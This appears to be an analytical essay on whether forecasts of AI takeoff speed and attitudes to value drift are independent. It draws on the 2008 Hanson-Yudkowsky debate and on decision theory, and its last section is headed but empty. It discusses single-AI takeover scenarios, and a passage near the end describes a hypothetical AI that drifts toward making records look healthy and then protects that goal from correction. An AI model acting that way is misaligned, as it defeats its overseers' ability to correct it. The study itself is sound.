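# Whether beliefs about AI takeoff speed and attitudes to value drift are independent

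## The 2008 debate and the two questions in it

In writing about artificial intelligence, takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Forecasters disagree about how long that period will last and whether one project will come out of it able to overpower everyone else. They also disagree about values. Whoever shapes the future, whether people, AIs or copies of people running on computers, may come to want things that people today do not. This change is called value drift. People with a low tolerance of drift think a future run by minds with substantially changed values would lose most of its worth, while people with a high tolerance think such a future could still be good, or good enough, even if few in it shared our values. The people who disagree about takeoff often disagree about drift too, so the two disputes are easy to mistake for one.

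Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated both questions together in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky is an AI theorist and the leading figure at the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They replied to each other in long posts, sometimes daily, and continued in the comments. Carl Shulman and James Miller contributed guest posts. Most of the exchange took place in November and December (Häggström 2013).

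MIRI later collected the posts and a selection of the comments in a free ebook of about 730 pages, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. The book also includes a transcript of a live rematch at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011 and Kaj Sotala's summary of the whole argument. The index of posts in the LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* also lists rounds from 2014 and 2017.

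Hanson and Yudkowsky each spent a good deal of the book summarising the other's views, and often got them wrong. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never supposed either of them began with a mostly good understanding of what the other thought. Each man's own statements are therefore better evidence of his views than the other's summaries.

### Common ground and two probabilities

On 18 November 2008, in a post called "Setting the Stage", Hanson listed the points on which he thought he and Yudkowsky agreed. Machine intelligence would be a development of almost unprecedented impact and risk. It would more likely than not arrive within a century, though progress so far did not strongly suggest the next few decades. Two routes looked feasible: programmers might write an AI directly, using a few big insights and many small ones, or engineers might scan a particular human brain and run a working computer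 copy of it, called a whole-brain emulation or "em". Mathematics and deep insight could be powerful compared with trend-fitting, and long historical trends were suggestive, but not strongly so. Some people should be thinking about how to create "friendly" machine intelligences. Sotala's summary repeats the list almost unchanged, omitting only Hanson's remark that many people say silly things on the subject.

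Hanson accepted from the start that work on friendly AI was worth somebody's time, but he disputed how urgent it was and whether Yudkowsky's approach was right.

The two men disagreed modestly about which route would succeed first. Yudkowsky expected programmed AI, while Hanson expected ems, because trend projections put them two to six decades away and most older AI researchers thought success by direct programming was many decades off. Hanson wrote that their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would "suddenly and without warning change from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful". He put that chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

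These are the only two probabilities in the debate for its central event, and they are easy to read too much into. The higher one is Hanson's estimate of Yudkowsky's estimate, and it is only a lower bound. In the comments printed in the book, Yudkowsky replied to the post by crediting the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, and he did not dispute the number. Three weeks later he wrote that he could not make himself believe in the future Hanson described, which suggests that his own probability was well above the lower bound.

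The event to which Hanson gave a probability of "under 1%" is also narrow. It has to involve one system, written by programmers, that changes suddenly and without warning. His estimate doesn't cover a takeover by ems, a takeover that rivals saw coming for two years and could not stop, or explosive growth across the whole world economy, so it was not a forecast that AI would change things slowly.

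### Speed and locality

Yudkowsky took from Good the idea that an AI able to rewrite its own code can improve its ability to make improvements, and that the improved version then finds the next improvement sooner. People who design AI today can't do this because they cannot redesign their own brains. Yudkowsky thought the process would die out below some level of ability and run away above it, and he and Hanson called the runaway "foom". In Hanson's restatement, within a few weeks a single AI goes from weak and unnoticed to strong enough to take over the world. Häggström describes the same scenario as taking "weeks or even hours".

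On 5 December Yudkowsky offered a small piece of mathematics to show why feedback of this kind changes the shape of a growth curve. Suppose that chips get faster exponentially, doubling every eighteen months, while human engineers who think at a constant speed design them. In suitable units the speed of computers at time *t* is

s = eᵗ.

Now suppose that the engineers are themselves software running on the chips they design. Progress then depends on how much thinking time *y* they have had, and thinking time passes at the speed of the chips:

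dy/dt = eʸ, which gives y = −ln(C − t).

This expression goes to infinity at a finite date *C*. In a stepwise version, the first doubling takes eighteen months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the next eighteen months of thought take nine calendar months, the next four and a half, and so on. The series adds up to thirty-six months.

Yudkowsky called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic", because physics would limit the curve at some point and someone would surely try to make the engineers smarter as well as faster. Hanson objected that it left out the usual items in even the simplest growth models. He said elsewhere that when several things each help the others grow, the result is usually still ordinary exponential growth, because other factors slow it.

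The example also shows that a takeoff could be extremely fast without anyone getting ahead, a point neither of them dwelt on. In it, Yudkowsky imagines the whole economy, including its engineers, factories and customers, running on its own chips, so everyone speeds up together.

A takeover therefore needs a further premise about who gets the gains. A takeoff is local when one project or system gains so much so quickly that it can overpower everyone else, and "foom" will have that meaning from here on. In a dispersed takeoff many parties advance together, so that none pulls far ahead, however fast the whole grows. (Dispersal concerns the gap between the leaders. People who are not among them can still fall a very long way behind.)

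Yudkowsky had a separate argument for locality. AIs with different designs would store what they learned in different forms, so they could hardly share knowledge, let alone improvements to their code. He pointed out that the makers of AI programs in 2008 sometimes bought raw data but almost never bought what another program had learned. Improvements would therefore stay in the system that made them and compound there.

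Hanson answered that visionaries always work on incompatible designs, while commercial software settles on shared standards. He also expected information to leak. Even in a race to build the first em (a brain emulation), with enormous prizes, he found it hard to see how the leading project could be much more than a year ahead.

Hanson tried to close the discussion on 7 December with the post "Wrapping Up". After going through his doubts about Yudkowsky's growth mathematics, he wrote that "the real sticking point seems to be locality". He restated this as a question about what makes an AI good. If an AI improves mostly by accumulating content, meaning many small pieces of knowledge and skill, then projects that share content will improve together. But if a few deep insights into architecture, its overall design, account for most of the improvement, whoever has them can get far ahead of everyone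 else. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's power would multiply it about a million times, and Hanson thought even that "nowhere near enough" for one project to take over the world. He had seen no evidence that so many powerful insights could be found so close together.

The motion at Jane Street in 2011 was also mostly about locality. The two men debated whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Yudkowsky, who argued for the motion, led 45 to 40 before the debate and trailed 32 to 33 after it. This result is probably weak evidence about AI, and Hanson himself remarked that contrarians usually win such debates.

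Hanson expected a transition that was fast by ordinary standards. He read the history of growth as a series of modes, each much faster than the last, beginning with animal brains some 600 million years ago, followed by humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He thought another jump looked due within a century or so. The transition would take a few years at most, and afterwards the world economy would double every week to month, compared with around every sixteen years now. An economy that doubled monthly would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Hanson gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before, but he corrected Yudkowsky for attributing a slower figure to him.

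Speed and locality do affect each other, through the size of a lead. If a project is one day ahead of its nearest rival and capability doubles once a month, the project is about 2% more capable. If capability doubles every hour, the same lead amounts to twenty-four doublings, a factor of nearly 17 million. Hanson found such rapid growth the hardest part of Yudkowsky's story to believe. He said it mattered because the timescale would be so much shorter than the leads teams have over one another and the time others need to react.

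The important factor is therefore how fast a system grows compared with how fast others can copy or stop it. A foom that took two years would support Yudkowsky's argument about as well as one that took a weekend, provided nobody could copy the gains in the meantime. And an economy that doubles weekly can stay dispersed if its secrets leak in days. Yudkowsky said at one point that the clash of worldviews between them had nothing to do with "the speed of an AI takeoff per se". He had been talking about large localised jumps in capability.

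### What "slow takeoff" means

Later writers mostly talk of fast and slow takeoff, and these labels have caused a fair amount of confusion. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. On that scale, Hanson's transition of a few years is moderate, and Yudkowsky's few weeks fall between fast and moderate.

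The most widely used definition comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who proposed in *Arguments about fast takeoff* to call a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, several times the present rate, while doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano expected a slow takeoff. He thought the disagreement was mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful general AI, because he believed weaker systems would already have radically transformed the world by then.

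From here on, "slow takeoff" means that stretch of years in which AI is visible and economically important but does not yet far exceed humans. This is still fast by everyday standards, and Tom Davidson, who modelled such a takeoff, considers the name a misnomer, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. He forecasts that AI will go from being able to do a fifth of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that.

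Christiano's test is useful because anyone with output statistics could apply it. But it measures only speed, so the result would be the same whether the output belonged to one company or to ten thousand. Hanson is the best-known opponent of foom, yet his forecast might count as fast takeoff under this test. If the economy went from doubling every sixteen years to doubling every month within two or three years, there might not be time for a complete four-year doubling along the way.

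Slow takeoffs are usually, but not always, dispersed as well, since years of visible progress give rivals time to copy. If we use someone's forecast to explain their attitude to values, or their attitude to explain their forecast, it matters a good deal whether the forecast is about the speed of change or the number of parties that remain in contention.

### Singletons and Friendly AI

A local takeoff gives its winner the option of becoming what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The term is broad enough that Yudkowsky's examples included a superintelligence with nanotechnology that it does not share, a federated world government with its own military, and a galactic operating system whose master account is controlled by an 80% majority vote. He added that having the option is a matter of technology. Whether the winner takes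 it, and what it then does to everyone else, depends on the winner's goals.

"Friendly AI" is Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals are reliably good and stay good as it improves itself. Hanson at first used the word differently, calling the conditions that make one competitor dominate the rest "friendliness factors" in a post of 16 November. His list included few rivals, few leaks and a design that depends on a few crucial choices. Yudkowsky immediately objected that he used the word for an AI's ultimate values and final behaviour. He said a mind more powerful than any other could be quite Friendly if it "doesn't run around killing people or telling them what to do", and that the post was really about local and global takeoff. Hanson apologised and reworded it.

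Even one of the people best placed to keep the two questions apart had confused them within the first week of the debate. On 5 December Hanson separated them himself. He used *project* friendliness to mean how the winners of a race will treat the losers, and *product* friendliness to mean whether the creatures will cooperate with their creators or rebel. He asked which was the main worry, and Yudkowsky chose the second "without the tiniest trace of hesitation".

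### Two things called value drift

Yudkowsky's worry about products includes one kind of value drift. An AI that improves itself keeps replacing parts of its own mind, and any replacement might change what it is trying to do. He wanted a system that could modify itself a billion times in sequence without altering its ultimate values, and he said the mathematics for building one did not yet exist. This drift happens inside a single system, possibly within days, and the designers can in principle prevent it by getting the design right before they switch the system on. Yudkowsky feared just as much that the AI would be given the wrong values in the first place, which would involve no drift.

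The other kind takes place across generations. Children want slightly different things from their parents, and over enough generations the difference can be large, without anyone having designed it. In "Evolved Desires", also from 5 December, Hanson argued that selection would shape what future creatures want wherever many powers compete, and that theorists could partly predict the direction. One of his examples was patience. Creatures that reproduce sexually value resources a generation from now about half as much as resources today, because the kin who will use them are only half related to them. This reason for discounting doesn't apply to creatures that reproduce asexually, including an em or an AI that copies itself whole. A world of such minds might therefore come to be run by beings far more patient than we are. That would be a change in values, but not everyone would regret it.

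Shulman used the phrase "value drift" in a comment during the debate, to mean something in between. He imagined a government that scans a few loyal experts and runs millions of copies of them. As the copies learned, they might stop agreeing with one another. Shulman thought the project could prevent this by regularly resetting the copies to saved states and by having earlier versions test how new experience had affected later ones. Hanson asked whether Shulman had ever watched twins fight, and doubted that the copies would stay united.

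Someone can be relaxed about values drifting across generations and still be horrified by the idea of one all-powerful machine whose goals drift as it modifies itself. The two kinds of drift differ in speed, in how many minds are involved, and in whether anyone is left to object.

### What each man advised

In "Wrapping Up", Hanson advised treating AI developers much as a sensible town treats people who keep dangerous dogs. Developers should have to show that they could pay for plausible harm their creations did to others, perhaps through insurance. They and their insurers would then have reason to test for trouble and to slow down where needed. Projects afraid of losing the race could buy shares in one another or exchange information, and common standards would keep any lead small. This advice rested on his view that law and property rights do more than shared values to keep the peace between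 large groups.

Yudkowsky advised people to solve the problem of Friendly AI before anyone built a superintelligence. That meant finding the mathematics of stable goals, working out which goals to give the machine, and building the first superintelligence very carefully, because he expected it to determine what came after. He opposed leaving the matter to economics, writing that "the easy, natural course is fatal" to ourselves and to all our hopes.

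## What it means for a forecast and a value attitude to be independent

By the end of 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky each had a forecast, an attitude to changing values and a piece of advice, and in each case the three fitted together. This suggests that the forecast and the attitude are linked, but whether they are depends on what we mean by "independent".

### Three senses of independence

Suppose someone is deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk. Her forecast is her estimate of the chance of rain, and her attitude is how much she minds getting wet.

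Two claims are logically independent if each can be true or false whether or not the other is true. A forecast of rain and a person's attitude to getting wet are independent in this sense. Whether it is about to pour or there is no chance of rain, the person may hate getting wet or enjoy it without contradiction.

Whether they are also statistically independent is a question about people, which a survey could answer but an analysis of what the views mean could not. Two views are statistically independent if knowing that someone holds one doesn't change the chance that they hold the other. For example, people who hate getting wet might also expect rain more often, because they look for clouds more.

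Practical independence concerns the decision. A forecast and a value attitude are practically independent if changing one never alters how much the other matters to the choice of action. Here they fail the test. Let *r* be the chance of rain, *d* how much she minds getting wet, and *c* the nuisance of carrying an umbrella. Taking the umbrella is better than leaving it by

*rd* − *c*.

If she doesn't mind getting wet, *d* is zero and the forecast makes no difference to what she should carry. If rain is impossible, her dislike of getting wet makes no difference either. The forecast and the attitude are multiplied together, so how much each one affects her decision depends on the other.

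Establishing independence or dependence in one sense does not settle the question in the others. A coherent story in which AI takes off suddenly and its strange values turn out fine shows only that the combination is logically possible. If a survey found that almost nobody held that combination, that would be evidence of statistical dependence (there is a little such evidence, discussed later). We still would not know whether Hanson would have changed his advice if he had accepted Yudkowsky's forecast. That is a question about practical dependence, and its answer could be the same whether or not people often held the two views together.

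### Four consistent worlds

To show that a forecast and a value attitude are logically independent, it is enough to describe one consistent world for each combination of the two. It helps to judge all of these worlds by the same standard. Suppose that a future is good to the extent that it is full of conscious beings who enjoy their lives, learn things and are fond of one another. The forecasts differ in whether the takeoff is local or dispersed.

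In one possible case, takeoff is local and changed values ruin the future. One laboratory's system improves itself for a month, until nobody can resist it. Its goals are mostly like its builders', but it gives no weight to whether anybody is conscious. It replaces everyone with machinery that does the same work, leaving nobody to enjoy the results.

Takeoff could also be local while changed values do little harm. Suppose another system gains power just as quickly. It has no interest in nations, families or art, and its projects would baffle its builders. But it leaves existing people alone, is curious and sociable, and creates many new minds that have long and happy lives.

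In one possible case, takeoff is dispersed and changed values ruin the future. Thousands of firms and cities develop advanced AI over forty years, and none is ever more than a few months ahead. Nobody attacks anybody, but customers keep choosing cheaper minds, which are the ones that never rest, play or become attached to one another. The economy eventually becomes enormous, but nobody in it enjoys anything.

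In the scenario where takeoff is dispersed and changed values do little harm, the same forty years pass, but sociable minds turn out to be better colleagues, so they prosper. Their descendants live well, though they find our loyalties about as odd as we find those of a feudal knight.

Each of these stories is consistent, so all four combinations are logically possible. The two dispersed worlds differ only in what sort of mind competition favours, which the definition of a dispersed takeoff leaves open. Someone could accept that a combination is consistent and still find it wildly improbable.

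The result depends on the definitions, though. Suppose someone calls value "fragile" if a small error in an AI's goals would ruin the future *before anyone could correct it*. Whether value is fragile in this sense depends partly on takeoff speed. If an AI's influence doubles every year and people need six months to find and fix a fault, its influence will have grown by about 40% in the meantime. If its influence doubles every week, it will have grown about 67 million-fold. On this definition, a slower takeoff makes value less fragile almost automatically. People who use it may believe they have discovered a link between fragility and fast takeoff that was already part of their definition.

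Whether people could catch an error in time is a different question from how good the future would be if nobody did. Tolerance of drift concerns the second question. In the world where customers choose cheaper minds, people have forty years to change course and fail to, and the loss is as complete as if it had taken a month.

Other terms can cause the same trouble. If "takeoff" means a takeover by a mind with alien goals, anyone who forecasts a takeoff is also forecasting a loss of value. If "drift" means only gradual change between generations, a sudden takeoff can't involve drift. The broader definition of drift, as change in the values of whoever shapes the future, covers change over a weekend as well as over a thousand years.

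### The value and the belief inside a drift attitude

The four stories vary the facts under a single standard of worth, but we could also vary the standard while keeping the facts fixed. Two people might agree about everything in the lives of our distant descendants and still disagree about whether the disappearance of families and nations was a catastrophe.

So an attitude to drift combines a value judgment about what is worth having in a future with a belief about how much of it would be lost if the values of those in charge changed. People seldom state the two separately, and it is easy to mistake pessimism about how much would be lost for a narrow view of what is worth having.

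Yudkowsky's January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* strongly expresses low tolerance for value drift, and most of it concerns a belief about what will happen. He wrote that any future would "contain almost nothing of worth" unless it was shaped by a goal system that had inherited human morals reliably and in detail. But in the same essay he said he had no problem with a galactic civilisation of beings who look nothing like him and pursue pleasures he couldn't begin to empathise with. He thought the future would look like that if things went right. He objected to the idea that such a future would arise without anyone aiming for it.

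He argued from examples of minds that lack a single human value. A mind with nearly all human values except the dislike of repetition might replay a single optimised experience until the end of time. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery, but not actual discovery, would settle for the feeling. He thought that losing any one of several such values would ruin everything, though he did not think this of every value. He also expected most possible goal-driven minds to explore only as much as was efficient and then repeat the best option they had found. He thought the human taste for novelty for its own sake was a particular product of evolution that other minds need not share. That is a factual claim about minds, and its truth does not depend on anyone's preferences.

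The essay's argument does not depend on how quickly the values disappear. Yudkowsky applied his claim to "any Future", so it would cover a civilisation that lost its inherited values over ten thousand years. His illustrations are less general, because in most of them a single mind controls everything. But a thousand such minds, each spending its share of the universe on its own pointless project, would be no better than one. Perhaps minds that had to trade and argue with one another would produce something better, but it is not obvious why they would.

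Suppose that ten things matter about a future, each scored from 0 to 1, and that drift takes one of them from 1 to 0 while the rest stay at 1. Someone who averages the scores will put the future at 0.9, and someone who multiplies them will put it at 0. They agree about what drift does, so their disagreement is about how good things combine, which is a matter of value. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, similarly suggest thinking of a future's value as a product of many factors, which makes mostly great futures rare even among those with high average scores. If all ten factors scored 0.9, for example, the product would be only about 0.35. They call moral views "fussy" or "easygoing" according to how demanding they are about reaching a near-best future, and find that most plausible views are fussy.

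Someone with a fussy view can still be relaxed about changing values if she expects the changes to be improvements. *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, a summary of this work by Forethought, a research organisation, treats the size of the target separately from the chance that society will find it. People might converge on the right moral view and act on it. Or only a few people might hold the right view, and compromise between them and everyone else might be enough to reach the target.

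Let *v* be the worth of a drifted future, on a scale where 1 is a future that keeps the values we would want it to keep and 0 is a worthless one. Suppose one person thinks there is a 95% chance that drifted minds would have empty lives and a 5% chance that they would have full ones. She values full lives at 1 whoever lives them, so her *v* is 0.05. Another person is certain that drifted minds would have full lives, but he cares almost exclusively about the survival of his own culture's ideals, and his *v* is also 0.05. Evidence about what AI minds are like could change her *v* completely but would not affect his, while an ethical argument might change his *v* without affecting hers.

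Attitudes to value drift include beliefs, which makes their independence from takeoff forecasts harder to establish. A pure value may have little to do with any forecast, but the belief in a drift attitude is itself a forecast of what minds with changed values would do, so it can share premises with a takeoff forecast.

### Why advice does not reveal its source

If people rarely separate their beliefs from their values, we might try to infer both from what they advise. Decision theorists have studied a general version of this problem since the mid-twentieth century. Much of their work starts from the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

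According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, Savage distinguished states of the world from outcomes. States are features of the world that a person can't control and is uncertain about, such as whether it will rain. Outcomes are the good or bad things that happen to her, such as a miserable wet stroll. She has beliefs about states and desires about outcomes. An act, such as setting out without an umbrella, assigns an outcome to every state, and its expected utility is

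*U*(*f*) = Σ *u*(*f*(*sᵢ*)) · *P*(*sᵢ*).

Here *f* is the act, *P* gives the probability of each state and *u* gives the utility of each outcome. Savage proved that if a person's preferences among acts satisfy a list of axioms, exactly one probability function represents her confidence in the states, and a utility function, unique except for the choice of zero and unit, represents her desires. This seems to let us infer beliefs from behaviour. If you would rather win a prize if a coin lands heads than win the same prize if it lands tails, you presumably think heads is more likely.

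The inference works for the coin because the prize is equally welcome whichever way the coin lands. Savage needed a similar condition in general, so one of his axioms, State Neutrality, requires that knowing the state not change how a person ranks outcomes. This condition is easily violated. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one. We can fix this by including the weather in the outcome, as in "lemonade in hot weather". But Savage's theorem also requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, which now includes an impossible act that provides "lemonade in hot weather" when it is cold.

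The same thing happens with takeoff. A future with changed values might be quite good if many parties share power and terrible if one machine has it all, so its worth depends on the state. If we include the takeoff in the outcome and describe the outcome as "changed values among many rivals", someone has to rank an act that produces many rivals in a world where one party has already overpowered the rest.

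Satisfying the axioms doesn't solve the problem either. The economist Elias Tsakas gives it an exact form: Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, starts with a person who gives each state *s* the probability μ(*s*) and has a utility function *uₛ* for that state. Now choose any other probabilities μ′(*s*), as long as none of them is zero, and rescale her utilities:

*u′ₛ* = *αₛ* + *β* · [μ(*s*) / μ′(*s*)] · *uₛ*,

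where *β* is positive. When we multiply the new utility by the new probability, μ′(*s*) cancels, and we are left with the old product times *β*, plus a constant that is the same for every act. The new person therefore ranks all acts exactly as the old one did. Her choices fix the products of probability and utility and leave the two factors open. Savage's unique probabilities come from an added assumption that utility is the same function in every state. This is the problem of state-dependent utility.

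Tsakas illustrates this with a woman whose husband is paralysed but may recover. For $10,000 she can buy insurance that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, and she is indifferent between buying and not buying. If money is equally valuable to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovering. But she loves him, and may have more use for money if he is well. If a dollar is worth three times as much to her when he is well, she must think the chance is 75%. If it is worth nine times as much, she must think the chance is 50%.

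Suppose one adviser thinks there is a 25% chance of a local takeoff. Another thinks the chance is only 1%, but weighs outcomes under a local takeoff 33 times as heavily as the first does, relative to outcomes without one. They will agree about every policy. An observer who saw only their recommendations might well think the second adviser's forecast was much more alarming than it is.

Using bets to settle this runs into the same problem. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Jean Baccelli (2015) describes an expert who believes that a certain candidate will win an election and thinks his victory would be an irreversible disaster. She would not care about any money she collected after he won, so she has no reason to bet on him, and people who infer her forecast from her bets will get it wrong. A bet on an AI takeover is similar, because someone who expects to be dead or past caring about money afterwards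 gains nothing by winning.

The economist Robert Aumann put a case of this kind to Savage in a letter, about a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. Baccelli considers several ways the man might react to her death. In one, he would give up all worldly concerns and prefer less money to more. Anyone inferring his beliefs from his bets would then conclude that he considers an impossible event more likely than the failure of the operation, though he actually gives failure one chance in three. Savage replied to Aumann that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it" until something better came along.

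Better methods have been developed since, but Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to use more than people's choices. One approach, developed by several decision theorists, is to ask people what they would prefer if the probabilities took particular values. The question to ask Hanson and Yudkowsky is almost the same: what would each advise if he accepted the other's forecast? If two people still disagree once the probability of a local takeoff is fixed, the disagreement must come from their values or from some other belief.

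Tsakas instead uses a side question in which the person has no stake. Suppose that the paralysed husband enters a drug trial in which half the patients get a placebo. His wife says that if he recovers, there is an 80% chance that he had the drug, and that if he doesn't, there is a 40% chance. Once she knows whether he recovered, she doesn't mind which he had, so her love for him doesn't distort these answers. Given the known 50% chance that he had the drug, her answers imply that she gives him a 25% chance of recovery overall and a 10% chance without the drug. This method would be hard to use for a local takeoff, because it pays people for accurate answers in each outcome, and they would have to care about being paid after the takeoff.

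Even a successful reconstruction of a person's beliefs and desires from her preferences might miss her actual thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* point out that someone's preferences could satisfy Savage's axioms and still be quite disconnected from her real beliefs and desires, although it is usually reasonable to guess that they match.

### A worked example

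An invented example shows what practical independence would require. The numbers illustrate the structure of the choice and estimate nothing.

An adviser has to choose between two strategies. She can try to control future values, for instance by building a Friendly AI first or by getting the world to agree on what new minds may want. Or she can rely on law and dispersed development, and let values drift. Let *p* be the chance of a local takeoff. A future that keeps the right values is worth 1, a drifted future after a dispersed takeoff is worth *v*, and an uncontrolled local takeoff is worth 0.

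If the takeoff is local, control works with probability *s*, so it is worth *s*, and relying on law is worth nothing. If the takeoff is dispersed, control works with probability *q*. When it fails the future drifts anyway, and whether it works or not it causes conflict with everyone who wants something else, at a cost of *k*. Control is then worth *q* + (1 − *q*)*v* − *k*, while relying on law is worth *v*. The difference is *q*(1 − *v*) − *k*. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities, the advantage of control is

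*ps* + (1 − *p*)[*q*(1 − *v*) − *k*].

Let *s* be 0.2, *q* be 0.1 and *k* be 0.05. For *p* we can try 0.01 and 0.10, the round figures from Hanson's comparison of his own forecast with Yudkowsky's. A positive number means the adviser should favour control.

| Worth of a drifted future | *p* = 0.01 | *p* = 0.10 | Favours control |
|---|---|---|---|
| *v* = 0.9 (tolerant) | −0.038 | −0.016 | only if *p* is above 1/6 |
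| *v* = 0.7 (in between) | −0.018 | +0.002 | only if *p* is above 1/11 |
| *v* = 0.05 (intolerant) | +0.047 | +0.061 | at every *p* |

The tolerant adviser recommends relying on law under either forecast, and the intolerant adviser recommends control under either, but the forecast still matters to both. When *p* rises to 0.10, the tolerant adviser's objection to control shrinks by more than half, and she would drop it if *p* rose above one in six. The adviser in between changes sides when the forecast changes. So if someone says that accepting a rival's forecast would not change his advice, we learn only that he is some distance from his switching point, and the forecast may still matter to him.

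The forecast also matters more to some advisers than to others. Raising *p* from 0.01 to 0.10 moves the tolerant adviser 0.022 towards control and the intolerant one only 0.014. The intolerant adviser already has a reason to want control in a dispersed takeoff, so the kind of takeoff makes less difference to her. In general, each unit of *p* adds *s* + *k* − *q*(1 − *v*) to the advantage of control. Because *v* is multiplied by *q* in this expression, the forecast and the attitude are practically independent only if *q* is zero.

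When *q* is zero, nobody can stop drift in a dispersed takeoff, so *v* drops out of the formula. The tolerant and the intolerant adviser then both rely on law when *p* is below 0.2 and switch to control above it. Someone who recommends leaving the future to law and markets may therefore be happy for values to change, or may be appalled but see no way to prevent it. With *p* at 0.01, the intolerant adviser favours control only if she thinks *q* is above about 5%, so a modest disagreement about whether control would work can change the advice as much as a very large disagreement about values.

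The assumption that an uncontrolled local takeoff is worth nothing also matters a good deal. It is reasonable if the winner kills everybody, but a tolerant adviser might think that a civilisation descended from a single AI would be worth as much as any other drifted future. If we also give it the worth *v*, the first term of the formula becomes *ps*(1 − *v*), because control now gains only the difference in worth between an undrifted future and a drifted one. The tolerant adviser then switches to control only if *p* is above two-thirds, instead of one-sixth. The intolerant adviser's threshold hardly changes.

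This version also reverses the connection between the forecast and the attitude. In the original example an adviser's tolerance matters less as a local takeoff becomes more likely, since everyone agrees that an uncontrolled one would be worthless. In the revised one it matters more, because control is likelier to work in a local takeoff than in a dispersed one, and how much anyone gains from successful control depends on *v*. If control were equally likely to work in both, with *s* and *q* both at 0.1, the advantage of control would be

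0.1(1 − *v*) − 0.05(1 − *p*).

Here the forecast and the attitude both affect the decision, but neither changes how much the other matters. Raising *p* from 0.01 to 0.10 adds 0.0045 whatever the adviser's values are. So practical independence is possible even when both are relevant, but it requires rather special assumptions.

All of these versions assume that the adviser cannot affect the chance of a local takeoff. Savage's framework requires this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a smoker for whom a similar assumption fails, because he is uncertain how long he will live and that depends on whether he quits. A later theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoids this problem by using the probability of each result given the act.

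Advice about AI may well change the probabilities too. Hanson recommended common standards partly because he expected them to keep any project's lead small. Going back to the original numbers, suppose the chance of a local takeoff is 0.10 if the adviser pursues control but only 0.05 if she relies on law. For the tolerant adviser, the disadvantage of control grows from 0.016 to 0.061, since a local takeoff would deprive her of a future she values at 0.9. For the intolerant adviser, the advantage of control falls only from 0.061 to 0.058, because she expects so little from a dispersed future that she gains almost nothing from making one more likely.

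## Fast takeoff with low and with high tolerance of value drift

In December 2008 Yudkowsky expected a local takeoff, and he thought that an AI whose values drifted during it would leave a future with almost nothing of worth. Ten years earlier he had expected much the same takeoff and wanted it as soon as possible, whatever the AI turned out to value. He wrote a great deal in both periods, so we can check whether his forecast changed along with his attitude.

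### How an AI's goals could shift and then freeze

In *What Core Argument?* (10 December 2008), Hanson estimated that Yudkowsky's scenario required a single AI to become more than 10²⁰ times as capable in about a week, which means sixty-odd doublings, or one every two to three hours. Yudkowsky replied that this didn't sound right. He expected people to need some years to bring an AI to a critical point. It would then have to improve by a factor of a hundred to a million to develop nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom), and would grow further after that.

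The next day he listed his positions, without defending them, in *What I Think, If Not Why*. He thought the critical point would come by the time an AI could write its own textbooks on AI theory, and probably well before. After that, the AI would quickly improve until it neared the limits of its hardware. He did not insist that this would take only a week, and said two years would be fast enough. Hanson answered that if people noticed the AI after one year, they might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky's scenario therefore depends more on secrecy the longer the takeoff lasts, and he thought that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

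The same list describes what he expected to happen to the AI's values by default. Researchers with shallow insight build an AI that can improve itself. At first it does so haphazardly, keeping changes that make it more capable on balance, and some of those changes also alter its goals. Eventually it becomes intelligent enough to guarantee that further changes will preserve its goals. Its values, including any accidental changes, then stay fixed forever.

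An AI might be built to cure diseases, with its builders tracking its progress through hospital records. One of its early rewrites speeds up its planning by treating a patient's record as if it were the patient. The rewrite passes every test because the records in the tests are accurate. Later the AI learns to protect its goals, because a successor with different goals would do less to achieve its current ones. But by then its goal is to make the records look healthy. Anyone who noticed the mistake at that point would be trying to change the goals of a system far more capable than they are.

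A little arithmetic shows why Yudkowsky did not think that testing could produce the design he wanted, whose values would survive a billion self-modifications. If each modification has a small, independent chance ε of altering the goals, the chance that they survive *N* modifications is

(1 − ε)ᴺ ≈ e^(−ε*N*).

After a billion modifications, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of error, the goals have only about a 37% chance of surviving. Raising that to 99% would require an error rate of about one in a hundred billion. No test programme could measure a rate that low, so he wanted something closer to a mathematical proof. The proof would cover how the AI searches for actions but not what those actions do in the world, because its designers can specify only the search.

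The calculation counts every alteration as a failure, which reflects a low tolerance of value drift. Yudkowsky did not expect the values to be tolerable once they froze, for reasons he soon gave in *Value is Fragile*. The process he described selects changes for capability, and he saw no reason for it to also select for anything people care about. Someone else could accept his account of haphazard changes followed by a freeze and still expect the frozen values to be tolerable.

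### Coherent extrapolated volition

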